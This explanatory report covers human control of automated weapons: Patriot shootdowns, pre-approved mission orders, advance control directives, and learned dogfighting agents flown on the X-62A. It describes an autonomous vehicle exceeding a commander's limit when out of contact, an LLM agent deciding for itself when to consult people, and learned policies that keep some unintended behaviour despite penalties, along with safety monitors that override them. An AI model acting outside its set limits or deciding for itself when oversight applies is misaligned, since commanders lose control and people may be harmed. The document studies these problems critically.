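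Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ. According to Central Command, a Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's jet for an Iraqi missile as he flew back to his aircraft carrier, and reported it to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The operators became "increasingly confident" as the reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) points out that the published summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken a plane for a faster missile.

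Hawley describes a different error. After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered launchers kept on standby, so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which switches on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile and homed on White's jet instead.

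A third account partly supports Hawley. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with one of the batteries but left before the shootdown. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) cites Army sources who said that an officer ordered the launchers brought up to operate, which set off an automatic launch. He also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Investigators could not replay the engagement the way the Vincennes inquiry had replayed the airliner's flight, so it may never be clear whether the original track was White's aircraft or a phantom.

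The investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, but Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. Hawley calls the board's recommendation an obvious case of hindsight bias.

### Authority without independent evidence

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it. The computer had already used the missing IFF reply as one reason to classify the Tornado as a missile, so when the crew treated the missing reply as confirmation, they were counting the same evidence twice.

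The reports about the F/A-18 had a similar weakness, because the command centre based its report partly on what the first battery had told it. To use made-up rates, if each of three posts has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a given aircraft for a missile, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. If one source of interference misleads all of them, that rises to about once in a hundred, and the second and third reports add nothing. The operators' growing confidence made sense only if the reports were largely independent.

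The operators also needed to know how often a missile symbol was likely to be false. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements. If the computer had mislabelled one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have shown 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so about four in five missile symbols would have been wrong. In a heavy missile attack with few aircraft in the air, the same computer would nearly always be right. Sound advice to trust the system could therefore become dangerous in a different war, even if the software stayed the same.

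Some crews knew the system was unreliable. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear on the screens of a battalion in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down an F-18. The soldiers struggled to tell false tracks from real ones, and the company's trainer could not reproduce the false ones for practice. The Army later admitted in an internal paper that a battery in Jordan had seen the problem before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

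According to Riggs's sources, the crew near Karbala could have checked the target's speed, but the missiles launched before anyone did. Officers at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight change to that of a missile. They had longer to examine the data, and they held their fire despite orders to launch. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but they suggest that operators could sometimes catch the machine's error if they had time to look at the measurements behind the symbol.

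The next day, the crew near Karbala saw fifteen missile symbols at once and lost contact with the command centre. Its officers no longer trusted the system, so they did not fire. They were probably right, because the sources believed the symbols represented friendly aircraft. But the officers couldn't tell which symbols were false, and if one had been a real missile, holding fire could have been as deadly as trusting the system had been earlier.

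### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory assigned Hawley to find out. He concluded that the Army had trusted Patriot naively, had not prepared its crews to oversee it, and had not recognised that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one by hand.

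Like Puscas, Hawley reports that supervisors' attention lapses in quiet periods. He adds that they become slower to notice trouble and take over as they get less practice at the controls. He also says that when they do step in, they need a deeper knowledge of the system than a manual operator would. But after 1991, the Army had reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Training was largely drills with set answers, so operators were no better than the computer at handling an unusual case. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

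Two other reviews reached similar conclusions about the training. The RAF board found that it had covered generic threats but not the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. The Defense Science Board described Patriot as operating largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, and judged this a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

Hawley had a stake in this explanation because he had been warning the Army about automatic mode for years. His 1992 working paper on the subject became Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). The Army's research institute published his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994), so his interest in the problem predates the accidents.

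He wants crews to practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the system. But he writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means, and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, longer courses will help less than a system that gives people more points at which to make a real decision. He still supports automatic operation against large missile attacks, where operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed.

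### Failed equipment or failed understanding?

The accidents may have had more to do with broken identification equipment and missing data links than with what operators understood, and the Tornado case strongly supports this explanation. The RAF board concluded that the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the shot. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because the battery lacked a direct link to its battalion. The board also thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

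But narrower criteria or a short delay might have saved the Tornado even with its transponder dead. McCarthy notes that the crew could have entered narrower criteria by hand if the battalion had told them to. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that several factors contributed to the accident, including the IFF failure, the criteria and the rules of engagement (Caplin, 2004).

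The F/A-18 case supports the equipment explanation less. The battery was in contact with its command centre, and the error spread through that contact. If Hawley is right that the track was false, a working transponder on White's jet might not have helped, because the computer was tracking something that wasn't there. His account points instead to the tactical director, who did not know or remember what automatic mode would do once the launchers were ready. In Central Command's account, the main problem was that operators treated agreement between related reports as proof.

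In the F-16 case, better shared information would probably have helped most, since the pilot needed to know where the friendly radars were. The Defense Science Board found both kinds of failure across the campaign. It reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft were far from sharing one picture of the sky. It also wanted operators to have more control. These remedies depend on each other, because a data link gives operators independent evidence only if they know how to use it and have time to.

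### What changed, and whether it worked

The first change was the standby order issued after the Tornado was shot down, which Hawley says contributed to the second shootdown. After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. This made another mistaken shot less likely but left Patriot of little use, because crews often have no time to ask permission before engaging a ballistic missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

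The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and brought incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach operators how to question and check the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened the training substantially, and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The ministry was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations by May 2004.

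There is little public evidence that the American changes worked. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, but it had lost its authority to fire and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. The lack of further accidents is therefore little evidence that crews had become better at catching errors. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The most direct evidence is Hawley's account that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for. He gives no figures, so it is unclear whether such incidents had become rarer.

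## Machine-readable orders: approving decisions before the mission

After the 2003 accidents, the US Army involved more people in Patriot's engagement decisions, but extra people help only when there is time to consult them. Commanders can also make some decisions before launch by writing orders that both people and machines can read. They already do this for single reactions to radar contacts, using Aegis doctrine statements. Several researchers want to extend the approach to whole missions, in which an armed vessel or vehicle may be far away and out of radio contact when it has to act.

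### Goals, branches and permission

The Naval Postgraduate School has built robot submarines since the 1990s. Phoenix, the earliest, ran a program that used general logical reasoning to do the job of a submarine captain. The program worked well at sea, but the researchers realised that nobody could, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, followed a fixed set of steps, so the researchers could work through every possible outcome and show that a mission would do what they intended.

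The school's Ethical Control project applies the Aries approach to vessels that may have to use force. Brutzman, Blais and Wu describe the method in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (2020). They developed it with funding from Raytheon, the maker of Patriot. They write a mission as a series of goals, each of which can end in success, failure or an exception. Exceptions include breaking an ethical constraint or being about to break one. Each outcome leads to its own next step. For example, a vessel that fails to deploy properly might move to a troubleshooting goal, while an exception might make it hold its position and wait for instructions.

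Planners can require human permission at any goal. In the project's lethal scenarios, a person must confirm what the target is and authorise force before the vessel may fire. The design lets that person give permission during the mission or store it in the order beforehand.

Software then checks the order before launch. The planners write it in a command language with terms close to ordinary naval ones, and the software looks for gaps, typing errors and numbers outside the allowed range. It also converts the order into an ontology, a formal description of how the goals, constraints and vehicle relate, and searches this for contradictions and missing prerequisites. The search could catch an order for a vessel with no camera to photograph a boat. Finally, the planners run the mission in a physics-based simulator.

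According to Brutzman and colleagues, commanders should also check each order and approve it only if they understand it well enough that their own crew could carry it out. If they don't understand it, the planners should rewrite it. A digital signature on the approved order would later show who issued it, and a log of all messages would show whether any had gone missing.

### A small mission, worked through

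The mission below and its numbers are invented. A commander sends an armed uncrewed vessel, the escort, to protect a merchant ship from attackers in small boats. Throughout the mission, the escort must stay inside its patrol area and must not fire if any other vessel is within 500 m of the target. An exception means the escort is about to break one of these limits.

| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
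|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the merchant ship | Go to 2 | Not there in 60 minutes: return | Return |
| 2. Identify the approaching boat | Hostile: go to 3 | Any other result: go to 6 | Go to 6 |
| 3. Warn it off | It turns away: go to 6 | It keeps coming: go to 4 | Go to 6 |
| 4. Get the commander's permission to fire | Granted: go to 5 | Refused, or no answer in 2 minutes: go to 6 | Go to 6 |
| 5. Stop the boat by firing | Boat stopped: go to 6 | Boat not stopped: go to 6 | Hold fire and go to 6 |
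| 6. Stay with the merchant ship and report | Relieved: return | Fuel low: return | Return |

This table has 29 complete routes, few enough for a person to read them all. Nine reach goal 5, and all nine pass through a hostile identification, an ignored warning and the commander's permission. The commander can therefore be sure before launch that, as long as the escort's software follows the table, the escort will not fire without permission.

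The order also has a flaw that a search for contradictions would miss. Once the escort reaches goal 6, it never looks for a second attacker. Every branch leads somewhere and no two instructions conflict, but whoever wrote the order planned for only one boat. The commander could correct this by sending the escort from goal 6 back to goal 2 whenever another boat approaches. That creates a loop, so the order would also need a stopping rule, such as a maximum of five rounds. Brutzman and colleagues list several such rules, including time limits and low power, but leave writing them precisely into the command language for later.

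A commander can tailor the same order to other settings without changing its structure:

| | Open water, working radio | Fishing grounds, working radio | Open water, jammed radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the boat (goal 2) | Escort's software | Software, then the commander from a picture | Software, and only if the boat has fired on the merchant ship |
| Clear distance around the target | 500 m | 1,500 m | 500 m |
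| Permission to fire (goal 4) | Live | Live | Stored in the order, valid from 06:00 to 10:00 |

The changes for the fishing grounds make the escort more cautious, because most of the boats it meets there will be harmless. The change for jamming has a larger effect, because it replaces live permission with stored permission. A person then no longer authorises each attack, and the escort becomes an autonomous weapon. The table of goals looks almost the same in both versions, and both would pass the logic checks. But a commander who stores permission at 06:00 is judging in advance every boat that the escort might meet in the next four hours.

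### What the project tested

Brutzman and colleagues wrote orders for four scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, an uncrewed vessel or aircraft finds a sailor who has fallen overboard and tracks him until rescuers arrive. It stays close enough to the ship for an operator to take over. In another, a vessel follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon, where the radio link may fail, so the order has to include default behaviour. In a third, a vessel protects a merchant ship from pirates, escalating from warnings to lethal force, and may run low on fuel or ammunition.

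In the hardest scenario, an enemy tries to trick an uncrewed vessel into attacking a hospital ship by having the ship give off a warship's electronic signals. The researchers compared two orders. Under the first, the vessel reacts to the signals at once, and a swarm of robots attacks the hospital ship. Under the second, the vessel checks the signals against other evidence and needs a person's permission to fire, so it holds fire, reports the threat and searches for the real enemy.

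This comparison illustrates the method but hardly tests it, because the researchers gave the reckless order no identification step, so any decoy would have fooled a weapon following it. The scenario also assumes that the person refuses permission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but did not. A test of the permission step would need real officers, a convincing decoy and little time to decide.

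The evidence from simulation is also incomplete. The researchers ran an eight-phase version of the sailor-overboard mission, with a person entering the outcome of each phase. They claim "simulated evidence of correctness" for all four missions but also write that demonstrations of the full method "are now needed for all missions". They had yet to test every branch automatically or run trials at sea.

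The reported lessons from the scenarios concern the command language and include no dangerous order that the software's checks stopped. The pirate mission showed that orders need loops and points where a person can break a deadlock. One existing instruction, for sampling the environment, was poorly suited to scanning the sea for ships. Another, for monitoring transmissions, did not distinguish sending from receiving. These findings are useful to the designers, but they don't show how many mistakes the checks would catch in orders that tired staff had written in a hurry.

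### The advance control directive

Storing permission in an order raises the question of what the commander's signature means. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) looks to medicine for an answer. In an advance care directive, patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when people cannot intervene in what an autonomous system does, for example because it acts too fast for them or so slowly that their attention fails.

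A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would prepare the directive. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that the commander could examine their decisions at a human pace. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the system in detail. Senior commanders would need a summary of the system's main decision points and, Devitt suggests, would take ultimate responsibility for its use.

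The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the law that applies. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and distinguish the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and the records the system must keep. Devitt also wants planners to think about inaction. For example, they should decide in advance whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol may reveal its position to help a stranded ship.

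She is less specific about when a directive lapses. It governs a system for "a specified temporal period", and each country would work out the details. An end time alone may not be enough, because in the escort mission, permission that runs until 10:00 becomes dangerous at 08:00 if a fishing fleet arrives early. A directive should therefore also list changes in conditions that end it.

The medical analogy is weakest on consent. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns her own body, and doctors must usually respect a refusal even if they think it foolish. A commander has no such right over the people a weapon may hit, who have not consented. Devitt accepts that the commander's own body is not at risk, but replies that the commander still risks legal blame and moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something wrong. Those risks give the commander a reason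 to be careful, but they don't make up for the lack of consent.

A closer parallel may be a hospital's standing order, which authorises nurses to give a drug to any patient who shows certain signs. Like a commander, the doctor who signs it decides about other people in advance and answers for the result. But a nurse can see that the order doesn't suit a particular patient and call the doctor, whereas a weapon out of contact has nobody beside it to notice such a problem.

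Care directives also have a mixed record. Devitt reports that they have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that much evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are deep enough to cover what happens. She thinks machines might do better, since designers can restrict what a machine does and it will keep to the agreement. That helps if the plan is right, but a machine that cannot depart from a wrong plan will carry out the mistake.

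Medicine offers a useful standard for judging a commander's approval. A patient's directive carries more weight if it was made after repeated, well-informed talks with experts, and misleading information can undermine it. By that standard, a commander who signs off on a system without learning how often it misidentifies boats in fog has not given informed approval to use it in fog.

### Command through intent

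Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrow Devitt's phrase but give the machine more freedom. They base their proposal on mission command, a practice in Western armed forces in which commanders state a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leave subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Devitt's directive would list the actions a system may take, but under this proposal the machine would work out its own actions from the commander's intent and might pass parts of the mission to other machines.

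They propose this to replace "meaningful human control", which they define as a person directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. They find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then restrict it so that a person can keep control. Constant control also depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the machine's advantage in speed. They argue that if the commander sets the purpose and the limits, the machine can act freely within them, which eases the tension between control and autonomy.

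This is persuasive for decisions inside the limits. The escort can choose its own course around the merchant ship without weakening the commander's control over when it fires, and the 500 m rule applies whether or not the radio works. But the tension remains when a machine cannot complete its mission within the limits and cannot reach anyone to ask.

Hepworth and colleagues' fictional example includes such a case. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses the one through trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. On the way, it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%.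 The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. It is already partway round when the news reaches the commander, who approves the change.

They present this as what a good human subordinate would do, and for an ambulance it probably is, since the soldier might die while the vehicle waited. If an armed vehicle treated its limits the same way, it could attack a target outside them, and later approval would not undo the attack. The 5% limit also stopped applying just when the commander could no longer enforce it. An order with branches could have covered this in one line, by allowing a detour of up to 10% if the radio failed.

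Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. They also say their approach does not try to predict what the machine will do, which may be impossible in some circumstances. Instead, designers and military users would shape its choices through constraints and preferences, and commanders would train with it to learn its limits. Commanders would have to accept less predictability than a table of goals provides. That may be acceptable for choosing a route but is much harder to justify for choosing a target.

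### When the order does not cover the case

No order can cover everything. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. The escort order overlooked something as ordinary as a second boat. A machine that interprets its commander's purpose could fill such gaps, but it would then make judgements the commander had not made.

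In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) makes this objection to armed forces using agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to combine sensor data and manage battles. Such an agent can take a goal in plain language, divide it into smaller goals, direct sensors and revise its plan from memory. Armed forces want these abilities, and she notes that the Pentagon's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that lets people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

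She worries that the same abilities let the agent make decisions that people used to make, including when to consult a person. Designers might require the agent to ask for help when it is unsure, but if a language model interprets that rule, the model decides what the rule requires. It might recall that tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time, and go ahead with less confidence than before.

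Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why an outcome happened. A person's final approval may not be enough. She compares it to the approval of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the video that proved the man's alibi. The prosecutor approved the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position as the prosecutor.

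She does not discuss orders with fixed branches, but they meet her standard fairly well. After a shot, investigators could identify the branch the escort followed, who approved it and who gave permission. The ambulance in the fictional example meets the standard less well, because its detour depended partly on how its software weighed the commander's priorities. As one safeguard, she suggests that an agent's control software include parts that no language model interprets. Designers could then let a model choose the route while a fixed rule governs when the vehicle may fire.

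Fixed rules still leave the problem of unforeseen situations, and the usual response is to keep the mission narrow, which limits what the weapon can do. Devitt thinks planning in advance may work for a limited set of functions, even if it fails for complex ones. A small area with few civilians produces fewer surprises and makes it easier to meet Robert Work's requirement that commanders know about the target and its surroundings.

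An expiry time helps because the longer an order runs, the more likely it is that something will happen that the order did not cover. If the chance of such an event were 2% each hour, the chance of at least one would be about 22% over 12 hours and about 62% over two days. The 2% rate is hypothetical, and a real one would vary with the place. A commander who renews permission every few hours can take account of what has changed.

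The order can also refer unlisted cases to a person, as the exception branches do in the Ethical Control project. If nobody answers, the vessel needs a default action, and how safe that action is depends on the mission. The escort can hold fire and wait, although the merchant ship may be harmed as a result. A ship with 15 seconds to stop a missile can't wait for an answer, and holding fire may be its most dangerous option.

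The machine also can't return an unlisted case to a person unless it detects that the case is unlisted. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports a truck with 95% confidence when an enemy has set up cardboard wheels to fool it. She adds that it may be impossible in practice to build AI that can detect when its own readings are untrustworthy. Brutzman and colleagues keep machine learning out of the rules about force but accept that it can help with identification, so their orders are exposed to the same kind of error. If the escort's software wrongly labels a fishing boat hostile, Goal 2 succeeds, no exception occurs, and the escort moves on to the warning. A commander who gives permission live can still catch the mistake, provided that the evidence includes more than the label. If the permission was stored, the only remaining safeguards are the other conditions in the order, such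 as the requirement that the boat has already fired on the merchant ship.

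## Air combat agents: behaviour learned in simulation and flown on the X-62A

In most of the cases so far, people wrote the rules a weapon would follow. Engineers can also let a program learn its own rules through practice, which suits skills that experts have but struggle to write down, such as dogfighting (close-range combat between aircraft). Since 2019 the US military has paid for programs that learn to dogfight in simulation, and in 2023 it let some of them fly a modified F-16 fighter against a human pilot. The designers decide what such a program should aim for, but they can't predict how it will act by reading the numbers inside it.

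### How a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program, usually called an agent, receives data about its situation, takes an action and gets a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns each situation into an action. In the earlier formula, *a = f(x, s, θ)*, the policy is *f*, but training sets the numbers in *θ* instead of a person entering them. Over many simulated fights, training adjusts those numbers to raise the expected sum of rewards:

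E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over all the fights the agent might have. The discount *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Engineers shape the agent's behaviour mainly through the reward. For a dogfight, they might write it as a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁ × damage done − *w*₂ × damage taken − *w*₃ × safety breaches

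The figures below are invented average results for three manoeuvres flown from the same position. Damage is a share of an aircraft's full health, and a breach might mean flying too low or too close to the other aircraft.

| Manoeuvre | Damage done | Damage taken | Safety breaches | Score with weights 1, 0.5, 1 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
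| Attack head-on | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −2.70 |
| Turn to get behind | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| Break away | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The head-on attack scores highest when damage taken has a weight of 0.5, but turning to get behind the opponent scores highest when the weight is 1. The switch happens at 0.55, so a small increase would have been enough to change the choice. If the engineers then raise the safety weight to 30, breaking away scores highest, which protects the aircraft but gives up the fight.

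Nobody sees a table like this for a real agent, because the agent meets a practically unlimited number of situations. Changing one weight may alter its behaviour in many of them, including some the engineers never thought about.

### Tailoring by training

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Lockheed Martin team used rewards to produce different fighting styles. One policy earned rewards for getting into the area behind an opponent where the opponent can't shake it off. Fighter pilots helped design that reward. Two other policies earned rewards for pointing the gun at the opponent from any direction, and differed mainly in how distance affected the value of a shot. The "aggressive shooter" earned more for close shots, so it took the most damaging shots but left itself open to counter-attack.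 The "conservative shooter" earned the same at any distance, so it held on to a firing position even when it scored little. A fourth policy chose ten times a second which of the three should fly the aircraft.

The team froze each policy after training it. Training took up to a month for each fighting style and up to a week for the policy that chose between them, so a commander could not retrain the agent the evening before a mission. Changing the agent's behaviour by retraining is much slower than editing a doctrine statement on an Aegis ship. The commander might be able to switch off the aggressive style, but someone would have to test the agent without it.

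Each fighting style is a neural network with 12,288 units in its hidden layer, rather than a list of rules. Even with only 20 inputs, such a network has more than 300,000 adjustable numbers, none of which alone represents "attack" or "break away". To judge its policies, the team measured their win rates and had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recorded fights. It then adjusted the rewards and trained again.

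Some settings that look technical also affect tactics. Lockheed's team used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, and the policies for its fighting styles made 50 decisions per simulated second. A reward five seconds away therefore counted for only about 8% as much as an immediate one. Someone who looked only at the weights would not know how heavily the discount counted against a slow, patient approach.

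Extra rewards can also encourage behaviour nobody intended, as DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Penalties do not always prevent the behaviour they target. In Lockheed's simulation, an aircraft lost if it flew below 1,000 feet, so the team penalised its agent for getting near that height. One early version still lost 7 of 300 evaluation fights by flying too low. The version the team entered in the competition lost none of its 300 that way, but the penalty could only make such a mistake less likely.

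### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether programs could learn to dogfight. DeMay and colleagues ran the trials at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight teams, including small companies, a university institute and Lockheed Martin, entered agents that flew simulated F-16s one against one. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and almost directly ahead.

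In the first rounds, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought the laboratory's own programs. The simplest of these flew straight and level, while the most advanced had learned by fighting earlier copies of itself. The teams fought each other in May 2020 and again in the three-day final that August. Heron Systems, which was not a traditional Pentagon supplier, won the last match against Lockheed by 16 kills to 4.

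Heron's agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual reality headset, and won 5–0. It won mostly with accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first flew towards each other. In the last fight, the pilot survived those early passes with sharp manoeuvres but still lost. According to Pope and colleagues, Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the course.

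The conditions favoured the agents. They received the opponent's exact position and speed, without the errors of a real sensor, and DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic. The pilot's headset displayed matching information, but he had to read it while the agent adjusted its aim many times a second. Defense News (2024) reports that the simulated agents had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, which may have made them more likely to attack head-on than a pilot trained to avoid collisions. The trials showed that a program could learn to win this particular game, but the organisers wrote that technical and cultural challenges remained before the technology was ready.

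### Twenty-one flights in a real F-16

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put learned agents in the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. The team made 21 test flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One (2024). After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* records that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights.

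In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first such tests in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. In a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), an officer at the Air Force Test Pilot School said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in little more than a second.

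Two safety pilots flew in the X-62A. They had a switch to turn the agent off but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. In the closest passes, they would hardly have had time to see what the agent did before deciding whether to take over. Much of their protection must have come from the distances the test plan allowed and from the order in which the team introduced more dangerous manoeuvres.

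DARPA did not announce who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that its purpose was to show "we can safely test these AI agents". DefenseScoop wrote that the Pentagon had not given it some information it wanted about the agents that flew the X-62A. Outsiders therefore can't compare the agents' success in flight with their success in simulation, which would be the most useful measure of how well the learned tactics transferred.

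The tests also left out many difficulties of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries, and that its missions were limited to air-to-air combat. Two later programmes are meant to fill some of these gaps. In the AIR programme, DARPA plans to study groups of agents that have incomplete and uncertain information. In the VENOM programme, the Air Force plans to use F-16s with operational sensors.

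### Limits outside the policy

Nobody could check these policies by reading them, so engineers added safeguards that did not depend on understanding the policies. The X-62A has a safety trip system, which disconnects the experimental software when the aircraft reaches a preset limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the system allowed the team to fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours.

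Runtime assurance uses a separate, simpler monitor that overrides a complex controller when it is about to leave a safe region. The monitor can do this without knowing why the controller chose a command. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one such monitor for the X-62A, based on a method called control barrier functions. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, *h* could be the height above that floor. The monitor then requires

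rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

so the aircraft may approach the limit only more and more slowly. With *k* set at 0.1 per second, for example, an aircraft 2,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 500 feet above it, the maximum is 50 feet per second, and at the floor it is zero. If the policy asks for 120 feet per second at 500 feet above the floor, the monitor reduces the descent to 50. It leaves safe commands alone. The calculation for a real aircraft is harder, because the monitor controls how fast the aircraft pitches and rolls, and those commands take time to affect its height.

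The team tested this monitor on several flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. It passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. But a human was flying, so the tests did not show how the monitor would work with a learned policy, which might push against the limits in ways no pilot would think to try.

A monitor is most useful for limits that engineers can measure and write down, such as altitude, distance or the edge of a permitted area. It could also block a missile launch until a person approves it. It can't check as easily whether a target is lawful, because that depends on what the target is. If the monitor uses the same mistaken identification as the policy, it will allow the attack.

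DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would trust an agent to dogfight while they managed the wider battle, so researchers at the University of Iowa measured that trust in test pilots flying L-29 jet trainers. The Patriot crews' experience in 2003 showed that more trust is not always better. To interpret the results, the researchers would need to know whether pilots trusted the agent less in situations where it performed badly.

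### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now buying uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed ones. In June 2026 it ordered two models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. It intends to have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft in service by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The Air Force buys the mission software separately so that the software is easy to update, according to D'Urso's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026).

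Singsit (2026), in *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*, reported in February that the Air Force had selected Shield AI as a software supplier. The choice was not final, and Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reported that three firms besides the aircraft makers were still competing. In late September, the general in charge said the Air Force was "getting close" to a decision, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. No decision appears to have become public by early December.

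In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an unmanned Fury in flight. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which the software interpreted and carried out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. Shield AI later said that its Hivemind software had carried out the directives, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and how much from rules that engineers wrote.

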